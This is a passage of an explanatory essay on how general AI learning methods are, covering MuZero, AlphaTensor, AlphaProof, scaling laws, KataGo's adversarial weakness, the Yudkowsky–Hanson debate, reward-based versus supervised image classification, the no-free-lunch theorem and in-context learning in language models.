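Dreamer used the same settings for every task but learned new weights from scratch each time. Hafner and colleagues leave "a single world model across domains" to future work. They contrast Dreamer with Gato, a DeepMind system that does many tasks with one network but learned them from expert demonstrations.

### Simulators, scores and checkers

AlphaZero's search tries out millions of moves without playing them, so it needs a simulator that gives the exact result of each. Board games have such a simulator, but most tasks outside games don't. Schrittwieser and colleagues removed this requirement in MuZero, which learns a model to use in place of the simulator. One part of the network turns observations into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third part produces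 move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The network is trained only to predict reward, value and moves correctly, so the hidden state does not have to resemble a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games, beating the previous best method in 42 of them. But it still had to play real games during training, in an environment that listed the legal moves at each turn and returned the rewards. The method also did not directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those in training, but in Atari the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because its learned model's predictions were less accurate there.

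In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Fawzi, Balog and colleagues applied AlphaZero's method outside ordinary games. Multiplying two 2 × 2 tables of numbers by the school method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his method twice gives a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables with 49. The team's system, AlphaTensor, found a way to multiply 4 × 4 tables with 47, in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

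To do this, the team had to turn the problem into a game. The starting position is a three-dimensional array of zeros and ones that records which products add up to each entry of the answer. Each move subtracts a simple pattern corresponding to one multiplication and loses the player one point. If the array reaches all zeros, the moves together form a correct method, and fewer moves mean a faster one. Simple arithmetic is therefore enough to simulate the game, score it and guarantee that the answer is right.

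Even so, the team had to modify AlphaZero. Each turn of the game usually has more than a trillion possible moves, so the system considers only a sample of them. The team designed a new network for three-dimensional arrays and trained it partly on artificial examples, which are easy to make by choosing the patterns first and then adding them up.

Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaTensor uses a single network for several tasks. Fawzi and colleagues trained it on tables of many sizes, up to five rows or columns, choosing a size at random for each game. They report that this produced transfer, meaning that training on one task improved performance on another. So an AlphaZero-style algorithm can produce one model for several tasks if people put those tasks in a common format and mix them during training, though the tasks here were all closely related.

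Mathematical proof is a much larger field, so it required more preparation. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a computer language whose software checks every logical step. Each move is a line of Lean code, after which Lean computes what remains to be proved. AlphaProof loses a point for each line, which favours short proofs.

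Lean can check proofs, but it does not supply problems. In chess, self-play produces varied games from a single starting position. A system meant to prove many kinds of theorem needs many starting points, and people had written far too few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. Before working on these problems, the network had trained on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and on 300,000 steps from human proofs.

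At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days.

AlphaProof spent most of that time learning. For each hard problem, it generated many variants and updated its weights by training on them. The trained model with a long search solved 43.7 per cent of a set of past Olympiad problems. With the extra training for each problem, it solved 58.3 per cent, but used far more computation. Part of AlphaProof's success therefore came from further learning on each problem rather than from what the trained model could already do.

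### More computation at the same game

AlphaZero's method is also well suited to studying scaling, which means increasing model size, training data and computation without changing the method. Researchers can measure the result as an Elo rating, which estimates playing strength from game results. A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 91 per cent.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero agents to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He found that the computation an agent needs can be calculated from the board size and the desired strength. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises the pattern, the Elo rating rises with the logarithm of training computation at the same rate for every board size, so each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. Jones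 had wondered whether strength would jump suddenly at some point, but it rose smoothly.

He suggested that each agent in effect has a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and that whichever agent picks the better strategy wins. If so, an agent with twice its opponent's computation should win about two games in three. He also found that agents could make up for less training with more search during play. This surprised him at first, because search seemed to take so much less computation than training. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network for all of them.

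Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a game of five in a row in which each turn ends with the rotation of a quarter of the board. They compared 1,326 agents in the first game and 714 in the second. If γ is an agent's playing strength, defined so that A beats B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), then

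$$\gamma \propto C^{\alpha}$$

where *C* is the training computation. The exponent α was nearly identical in the two games, although Pentago offers many more moves per turn. Strength also grew predictably with the size of the network.

These regularities hold across several games, so they show something general about the algorithm. For a trained model, they show only that more computation makes it stronger at the game it trained on, as more speed would have made Deep Blue stronger at chess.

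### KataGo's blind spot

Even within a single game, a highly rated program can have hidden weaknesses. KataGo, which also learned by self-play, was one of the best Go players in the world in November 2022, when researchers found a way to beat it. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how a predictable series of moves led KataGo into a blunder that even amateurs would avoid. Two years later, engineers still hadn't managed to make it reliable against such attacks.

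A likely reason is that self-play teaches a network about the positions its own games reach. If neither side plays for some odd formation, the network gets little practice with it. Its rating hardly suffers, because ordinary opponents don't play for that formation either. In such positions, KataGo resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's Alice once she leaves her memorised routes.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

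AlphaGo Zero had already revived an argument about how quickly AI might become broadly capable. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed over "foom", the idea that one AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to depend on knowledge of many separate fields and on specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky expected improvements in basic design to matter more.

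In 2017 Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for his side. It used no hand-made features or human games, its design was simpler than that of the earlier AlphaGo, and it was superhuman after three days of self-play. DeepMind got a stronger player by discarding all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky also pointed to the speed of the change. Within about two years, programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. He accepted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system which allows self-play. But he argued that if progress depended on accumulated knowledge and a large market in components, even a narrow success should not have looked like this.

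Hanson replied that computer science had produced simple, general tools for decades. Sorting methods and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, are superhuman at particular tasks in many fields, but they had not brought general intelligence close. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. Most useful software combines many of these tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of any AI that could do most of the work in an economy. He thought the best evidence would come from studying the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, and the human brain was the only one available.

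AlphaZero, which followed within weeks, strengthened Yudkowsky's case that a simple algorithm can be general, because the same procedure now worked for three games and had less knowledge of Go built in. It did much less to answer Hanson, who was asking what a single system could do across a very wide range of tasks. Dreamer, a later system, moved between very different tasks with almost no adjustment, as Yudkowsky would expect. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof, also later, kept AlphaZero's core but added new networks, artificial examples and a translator for mathematics, which is closer to the complicated combination of tools that Hanson described.

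## Why training on Go does not teach a network to classify photographs

DeepMind took the design of its Go networks from image recognition. In 2015 a team at Microsoft won the annual ImageNet contest with a residual network, a new type of network for classifying photographs. Two years later AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used the same type to play Go. A Go network and a photograph classifier can therefore have nearly the same structure, yet neither can do the other's task. Comparing them comes close to a controlled experiment, because the main differences are the training data and the objective.

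### One design for Go and photographs

Most of a residual network consists of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each output number from a small patch of its input, often three points by three, and uses the same weights for every patch. If some weights respond to a vertical edge in one corner of a photograph, they respond to vertical edges everywhere else. Silver and colleagues point out that this suits Go too, because whether a player can capture a group of stones depends on its liberties, the empty points next to it, and the rule is the same all over the board.

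The layers come in blocks. If a block receives the numbers *x* and its layers compute *F*(*x*), it passes on

$$x + F(x)$$

so the layers only have to learn a correction to what came in. This makes networks with many layers easier to train. AlphaGo Zero's network had 20 blocks in a three-day training run and 40 in a forty-day one.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained networks with and without residual blocks, a design from image recognition, on the same collection of games. The residual blocks made AlphaGo more than 600 Elo points stronger. Progress in image recognition thus produced a better Go program, but only because people copied the design. The weights started out random, so they contained nothing learned from photographs.

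A convolutional layer has an inductive bias, which is a set of built-in assumptions that favor some patterns over others that fit the same data. The assumptions are that nearby points are the most closely related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both suit photographs and Go well. They suit chess less well, since a queen can cross the whole board in one move and a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row. AlphaZero still learned chess with convolutional layers, so a network can learn a task that its assumptions fit poorly.

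The table compares AlphaZero's Go network with ResNet-50, a common 50-layer residual network. The amount of data and the image size for ResNet-50 come from *SERA* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper that uses ImageNet as a test.

| | AlphaZero's Go network | ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 17 grids of 19 × 19, or 6,137 numbers | 3 grids of 224 × 224, or 150,528 numbers |
| Meaning of the input | Each player's stones in the last eight positions, and the colour to play | Brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel |
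| Output | 362 move probabilities and a predicted result | 1,000 class probabilities |
| Training data | 21 million games of self-play | 1,281,167 labelled photographs |
| Target for the output | The search's move probabilities and the actual result | The label |
| Source of the target | The rules of Go and the program's own search | People |

### What the Go network would do with a photograph

Someone would have to turn a photograph into a Go position before putting it into the Go network. Shrinking it to 19 × 19 would keep 361 pixels out of 50,176, less than 1 per cent. Replacing dark pixels with black stones and light ones with white stones would remove the colours and most of the shading. A picture of a spaniel would become an arrangement of stones unlike any in a real game.

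Given a photograph converted to the right format, the Go network would still produce an output, because its arithmetic works on any numbers in that format. It might favour a move in the upper right corner and predict a win, but none of its outputs represents a category of object, such as a spaniel.

As with the chess network, engineers could fix the format by replacing the first layer with one that accepts three colour grids and the last with one that has 1,000 outputs. Suppose they trained only these new layers on labelled photographs and kept the Go-trained layers between them unchanged.

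The middle layers of a network trained on Go would probably be poor at telling animals or objects apart. Gradient descent changed their weights only in ways that reduced the error in predicting moves and results. Detecting a group with one liberty left reduces that error, so training can teach the network to do it, but the shape of a spaniel's ears never affected the error. A few of the early layers might still be useful, since both Go positions and photographs contain contrasts between neighbouring points, but any benefit would be accidental.

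If the engineers also let training change the middle layers, the network could become a good classifier, given enough photographs. It would then have learned to classify from the photographs, and the Go weights would only have been a starting point. It might also lose its skill at Go, because nothing in the new objective would preserve it.

### Running AlphaZero's algorithm on photographs

Whether AlphaZero's training algorithm could learn image classification from scratch is a separate question. The cross-entropy term that its loss applies to moves would need almost no change, because cross-entropy is also the usual measure of error in image classification.

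Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that supervised learning is at the core of systems as different as language models and game-playing programs. In his view, they differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the training targets. For example, AlphaGo Zero's developers also trained the same network design to predict human experts' moves, which amounts to classifying positions into 362 classes. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught one beat it at Go within its first 24 hours of training, because self-play with search had produced better targets than the experts had.

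The rest of AlphaZero's procedure depends on having an opponent and a sequence of moves to plan, and image classification has neither. Naming a photograph does not lead to another photograph, and each answer can be scored immediately. Search would therefore have nothing to look ahead to, although it greatly improves play in Go. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

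With photographs, a search could only try one class after another and check the score each time. If there were no limit on these checks, it would find the correct class within 1,000 tries. Training the network to match the search's result would then be supervised learning with a slow way of looking up the label.

If the system gets a score for only one guess, self-play reduces to guess-and-reward. The network gives each class a probability, and the program picks a class at random according to those probabilities. The reward is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the update makes rewarded guesses more likely. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem. *Contextual Bandit with Adaptive Feature Extraction* (2018) notes that it is much harder than ordinary supervised learning because the system learns the true label only when it guesses correctly.

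### Bits in a label and bits in a reward

Information theory can measure the difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a photograph is equally likely to belong to any of 1,000 classes, its label carries log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10.

A reward has only two possible values. If the probability of a correct guess is *q*, the reward carries

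$$H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. A uniform random guess has *q* = 0.001, which gives 0.0100 + 0.0014, or about 0.011 bits. The label therefore carries roughly 870 times as much. A correct guess does reveal the label and all 10 bits of it, but this happens only once in 1,000 guesses on average. Every other guess rules out just one class.

The gap narrows as accuracy rises. Suppose the network gives its top class a probability of *q*, is right that often, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. The label then carries *H*(*q*) + (1 − *q*) log₂ 999 bits and the reward for guessing the top class carries *H*(*q*), so the gap is (1 − *q*) log₂ 999 bits.

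| Probability that the guess is right | Bits in the label | Bits in the reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.011 | about 870 |
| 0.1 | 9.44 | 0.47 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5.98 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 1.47 | 0.47 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.2 |

Learning from rewards therefore works worst at the start of training, when the network's weights are random. These figures measure only the information available, and how much of it a network learns also depends on the update rule.

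*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar result about the updates themselves. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, supervised learning raises log *p*, while ordinary reinforcement learning raises *p*, which is the expected reward. The two slopes are related by

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

The supervised update is 1,000 times as strong as the reinforcement learning update when the correct class has a probability of 0.001, but only 1.1 times as strong when the probability is 0.9. Reinforcement learning therefore puts much less weight than supervised learning on the photographs that the network classifies worst. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same connection in the opposite direction, starting from a reward for accuracy and replacing *p* with log *p* to get cross-entropy.

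One remedy is to guess many times for each photograph and average the update over only the correct guesses. In image classification, one correct guess is then enough to produce the update that the label would have given. But a correct guess may take many tries. With uniform guesses, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is 1 − 0.999^*N*, which is 1.6 per cent for 16 guesses, 12 per cent for 128 and 64 per cent for 1,024.

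Researchers have used all three of these numbers on ImageNet. *SERA* describes training a ResNet-50 from random weights with an average of either 16 or 128 guesses per photograph. Each of the 100,000 training steps used 256 photographs, so the larger setting required about 3.3 billion guesses. Supervised training for the same number of steps would have used 25.6 million labels, counting repeats. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes a run with 1,024 guesses per photograph, or 262,144 per step. In both cases the researchers already had the labels and used them to calculate the rewards. ImageNet was a useful test because they could calculate a network's exact chance of success on each photograph.

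### A classifier trained from logged rewards

Outside such tests, learning from rewards makes sense when nobody has the labels. A website's log records which advertisement a visitor saw and whether they clicked it, but not whether they would have clicked a different one. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, developed a method for training networks on logs like this and tested it on photographs.

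One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 pictures for training. A hand-coded program guessed the class of each picture and was wrong about 49 per cent of the time. A log recorded each picture, the program's guess, the probability with which it had chosen that guess, and whether the guess was right. A 20-layer residual network then learned from this log, without making any guesses of its own.

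The method has to correct for the program's habits, because the log contains many examples of the guesses the program preferred and few of the others. If the program chose "frog" with a probability of 0.2 and the network now gives "frog" a probability of 0.6, that guess counts three times. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\delta_i - \lambda)\,\frac{\pi_w(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

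Here δ is 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one. The fraction is the network's probability for guess *y* on picture *x*, divided by the program's probability for the same guess.

The constant λ turned out to be essential. If it is 0, right guesses add nothing to the sum, so the network can lower the sum by moving probability away from the wrong guesses in the log, whether or not that probability moves to the correct class. Networks trained this way did worse than the program that produced the log. With λ at 0.9, a wrong guess has a factor of 0.1 and a right guess −0.9, so the network lowers the sum mainly by making right guesses more likely. Joachims and colleagues found that values between 0.8 and 1 worked well.

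The network's error rate fell from 13 to 8.2 per cent as the log grew from 50,000 to 250,000 guesses. With enough guesses, it matched a network trained in the usual way on all 50,000 labels. Rewards can therefore teach a network to classify photographs, though in this case it took up to about five guesses to replace each label.

This was a fairly easy test of learning from rewards. The program's guesses were right about half the time, and each right guess revealed the label. Guessing at random would have been right one time in ten on CIFAR-10 and one time in 1,000 on ImageNet-1k. The rewards were simulated from the true labels, so the experiment did not test learning from feedback as unreliable as real clicks.

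### Where the photographs and labels come from

AlphaZero could produce its own games of Go because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Photographs of real animals have to come from cameras, and the correct names from people, because people decide which dogs count as spaniels. Training a network by rewarding correct guesses still requires those names, because something has to determine whether a guess is right.

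Engineers could design a version of self-play in which one network draws pictures and another names them. The two might agree on a system of names, but nothing in the game would make their name for a spaniel the one people use, or make the drawings look like spaniels. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), the blog post that announced the Go program, mentions image classification among the fields where progress had often relied on enormous amounts of human expertise and data. Self-play removed that dependence in Go, but it does not remove it for naming photographs.

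### The no-free-lunch theorem

Gradient descent and residual networks have worked for both Go and photographs, but a well-known mathematical result seems to limit how general such methods can be. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) discusses a version that David Wolpert proved in 1996. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the examples, all learners have the same accuracy on examples they have not seen. With two classes, that average is 50 per cent.

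Suppose a learner has studied some labelled pictures and must now predict whether each of two more shows a cat. There are four possible ways to label the two pictures. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings and neither right under the fourth. Its average accuracy across the four is 50 per cent, whether it calls a picture a cat because the picture resembles the earlier cats or because it doesn't.

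The theorem assumes that every labelling is equally likely, in which case the labels already seen reveal nothing about the rest. Goldblum and colleagues illustrate how severe this assumption is with a sequence of one million 1s. Under the assumption, the next number is as likely to be 0 as 1. People have often cited the theorem to argue that each problem needs a specially designed learner, but that argument depends on the assumption holding for real problems. If it did, any advantage a learner had on some problems would come with an equal disadvantage on others.

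Another version of the result does not average over problems. Every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly. This matters in practice only if people want to solve tasks of that kind.

The theorems are about learners, and the same learner can succeed at both tasks given the right data, so neither version explains why the Go network fails on photographs. The Go network is a trained model facing inputs unlike anything it trained on, which Goldblum and colleagues treat as a separate kind of failure.

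### Real data are far from random

Their reply to the no-free-lunch argument relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Legg and Hutter used the same measure to give simpler environments more weight. Nearly all possible data are close to random and have no description much shorter than the data itself. At most a fraction 2^(1−*k*) of all strings of a given length can be shortened by *k* bits or more. For *k* = 20, that is about one in 524,000.

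Real data are very different. A standard compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. When Goldblum and colleagues shuffled the data first, the program reduced it only to 837 megabytes. Much of the saving must therefore have come from patterns in the order of the text. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.4 gigabytes in its original order and 9.7 gigabytes when shuffled.

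Labels can be compressed too, with a trained network as the compressor. Storing a label takes about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the network gives it. A label with a probability of one half takes one bit, compared with about 10 bits for a label chosen at random from 1,000 classes. Even with the network itself included in the compressed file, this method achieved large savings on CIFAR-10 and on most of the tables of data tested, which would not be possible if the labels were random.

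If real problems mostly have simple patterns, a learner that prefers simple patterns can do well on many of them. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks have this preference, starting with a deliberately unsuitable task. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special connection, which violates the main assumption behind convolutional layers. Small convolutional networks still learned to predict the labels well. The researchers trained a new network for each table, so the result concerns the range of problems the learner can be trained on.

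They also generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from *i* × (*i* + 2), and measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 gave to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly.

GPT-3 might have picked up its preference for simple sequences from its training text, so they also tested untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model. They defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0, 1, 0, 1 has a complexity of 2. Among sequences of ten numbers, the untrained networks produced simple ones much more often than complex ones, but the effect was tiny for longer sequences. Random sequences of 100 numbers had an average complexity of 98.4, compared with 98.0 for sequences from untrained networks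 and between 46 and 61 for sequences from trained ones. Untrained networks have some preference for simplicity, but in this test most of the preference came from training.

### One learner for small and large collections

Choosing a learner to suit the amount of data is another common form of specialisation. Goldblum and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network, with ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and learns which to combine, and it has much less built-in structure than a convolutional network. GoogLeNet did better on the small CIFAR datasets, while ViT-B/16 did better on the larger ImageNet.

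They then combined the two networks' scores for each class in the proportion

$$c \times \text{ViT} + (1-c) \times \text{GoogLeNet}$$

and added a penalty that grew with *c*². The penalty made the combination rely on GoogLeNet unless the larger network fitted the training data better.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
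| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two collections and came within about three points of it on CIFAR-100. The same recipe works for different amounts of data, but the weights were different for each collection and all three tasks were image classification.

The ImageNet column also bears on how much structure people have to build into a network. Rothschild writes that networks can feasibly learn visual recognition only with the kind of structure found in convolutional networks. The vision transformer's lead over GoogLeNet on ImageNet suggests that this claim is too strong. But the transformer's poor results on the CIFAR collections suggest that built-in assumptions help when data are scarce. Rothschild argues more generally that a learning mechanism can work across many fields and still depend on assumptions suited to each one.

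Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program could choose even those assumptions automatically, by training many kinds of network and keeping whichever did best on examples held out from training. They calculate that with 20,000 such examples it could choose among 100 million models, and the winner's accuracy on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on those 20,000. The choice also requires little information, since programmers have written a nearly state-of-the-art vision network in 280 characters of code. But training 100 million models would be wildly impractical, as they acknowledge, and the calculation does not guarantee that any of the models would be good.

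They describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept and accept that no one can prove mathematically what real data are like. They also reject the idea that the transformer, the design used in GPT-3, is a universal learner. A standard transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many simple procedures that need more steps. In the research they cite, transformers trained on recursive problems, where the same step applies repeatedly to its own result, often learned shortcuts that failed on new cases.

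## Language models: predicting varied text with one network

AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game partly because each game had its own input and output format. Tasks written as text share one format. A history question, a sum and a sentence to translate are all sequences of words and symbols, as are their answers, so one network can handle all of them.

A program splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network, usually a transformer, takes a sequence of tokens and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares a token with the ones before it and copies information from the best matches. To write text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

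### Next-token prediction

Training by next-token prediction raises the probability that the network gives to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This is the cross-entropy used in image classification, with tokens in place of classes. The correct answer at each point is the next token, so nobody has to label the text. ImageNet-1k has about 1.3 million labelled photographs, whereas GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens.

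The table shows three texts that stop just before a token. The probabilities are invented, the logarithms are natural, and each answer counts as a single token for simplicity.

| Text so far | Next token | What it requires | Probability early in training | Loss | Probability later | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra | A fact | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 17 + 25 = | 42 | A sum | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
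| English: I am cold. French: J'ai | froid | A translation | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The average loss drops from 1.77 to 0.28. The network can't get a low loss on all three texts without improving at geography, arithmetic and French, even though the formula includes none of these subjects.

Much of the improvement on a text can come from cruder patterns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained network gives "Canberra" a probability of about 1 in 50,000, for a loss of 10.8. If it learns only that a city comes next, and spreads its probability evenly over 100 cities, the loss falls to 4.6. Only removing that remaining 4.6 depends on the fact itself. A network could also memorise that 17 + 25 is 42, but a method of adding would lower the loss on far more texts, because there are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers and 810,000 of two three-digit numbers.

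### From one objective to many tasks

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper on GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, explains why this objective covers many tasks. Supervised training in translation scores a network on how well it predicts the words of a translation, given the original sentence. If a web page contains a sentence followed by its translation, next-token prediction scores the same words in the same way. A model with the lowest possible loss on all text would therefore have the lowest possible loss on the translations in it. The same applies to quizzes with answers, articles with summaries and records of chess games.

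The argument is about a perfect predictor. In practice, if a task accounts for one token in a million, a network can fail at it with almost no effect on its average loss.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out what a perfect predictor has to distinguish. The theory assumes a finite set of world states, meaning situations that a text might be about. A model may treat several states alike, which puts them in one group. If *Y* is the next token, *C* the text before it, *W* the state and *X* the group, the lowest loss the model can reach is

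$$H(Y \mid C, W) + I(Y; W \mid C, X)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model could identify the state exactly. The second, the excess loss, is the loss added by grouping together states that require different next-token predictions.

Suppose the states are France and Germany, equally likely, and the training texts mention only which continent the country is in. A model that treats the two alike has no excess loss, because the answer is always Europe. On texts about capitals, its best prediction is a probability of one half each for Paris and Berlin, which gives it an excess loss of one bit per answer.

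Dalla Riva uses this to compare a generalist, trained on an even mixture of tasks, with specialists trained on one task each. If the generalist has no excess loss on the mixture, it has none on any of the tasks, so it matches every specialist at its own task. A specialist that merges two states must have some excess loss on any other task that separates them. Such a generalist does strictly better than that specialist on any mixture that includes the other task.

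The theorem assumes that the generalist has already reached zero excess loss and that every model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it has. Even then, the generalist only ties the specialist on the specialist's task. A real network has limited size and training, and Dalla Riva also shows that no available model can reach the minimum loss if all of them have to merge some states that the training texts separate. In these cases, the theorem doesn't rule out a specialist beating the generalist at the specialist's own task.

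### GPT-2, GPT-3 and in-context learning

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and trained on about 8 million web pages. Its developers then tested it on tasks without further training, by giving it the beginning of a text whose natural continuation was the answer. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article, as people do online before summarising something. To get a translation, they wrote several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, then a new English sentence and an equals sign.

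GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems at answering questions about a passage, even though those systems had trained on over 127,000 examples of the task. But its translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. Its developers had removed non-English pages from the training text, which left only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes.

GPT-3 used much the same method with 175 billion weights and more varied data. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with different numbers of examples in the prompt, the text given to the model. They used the term in-context learning for picking up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. BLEU, in the last row, measures how closely a translation overlaps with human ones.

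| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 77% | about 100% | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34% | 66% | 80% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| English to French (BLEU) | 25 | 28 | 33 |

Examples helped on every task, although partly, perhaps, by showing the model which task to do and how to lay out the answer. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. But it had not learned a method that worked reliably for numbers of any length either, since its accuracy fell steeply with longer numbers and its errors included failing to carry a 1. Later models are much better at arithmetic.

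Researchers can see in small networks how a model learns without changing its weights. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. The first attention layer tags each symbol with the symbol before it. The second finds the places where that previous symbol matches the current one and collects the symbols that appear there. If the current symbol is 3, and earlier 3s were followed by 7 four times and by 2 once, the network predicts 7 with a probability of about 0.8. The same weights produce different predictions for a sequence with different transition probabilities.

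### How many tasks a network needs

A model that appears to learn a new task from its prompt may only be recognising one from its training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, separated the two possibilities by training transformers on a kind of task they could count. Each task is a list of eight hidden numbers, **w**. The prompt contains up to 16 examples of an input **x** with its output

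$$y = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$$

and the network has to predict the output for another input.

Raventós and colleagues compared the network with two ideal methods. The memorising method assumes that **w** is one of the lists used in training and averages those lists according to how well each fits the examples. The general method, ridge regression, estimates **w** from the examples and allows for any list. In a version with a single hidden number, it estimates

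$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum x y}{\sum x^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. Suppose the training tasks were *w* = 1 and *w* = 3, and the prompt comes from a new task with *w* = 5, with the examples *x* = 1, *y* = 5 and *x* = 2, *y* = 10. The memorising method settles on 3, the closer of its two tasks, and predicts 9 for *x* = 3. The general method estimates 25 / 5.25, or about 4.76, and predicts 14.3. The true answer is 15.

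With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the general method. The effect of training on more examples of the same tasks changed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 and 33,000). Below this threshold, more examples pushed the network towards memorising and made it worse at new tasks. Above it, they brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

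The network needed few training tasks compared with the infinite range of tasks it could then solve. Doubling the length of **w** only about doubled the threshold, although the space of possible lists grows exponentially. In this experiment, larger networks needed more varied training before they generalised. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold.

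Raventós and colleagues did not know how to count the tasks in ordinary text, so the threshold has no direct equivalent for GPT-3. Their result is still relevant to scaling because adding data of the same kind can make a network narrower.

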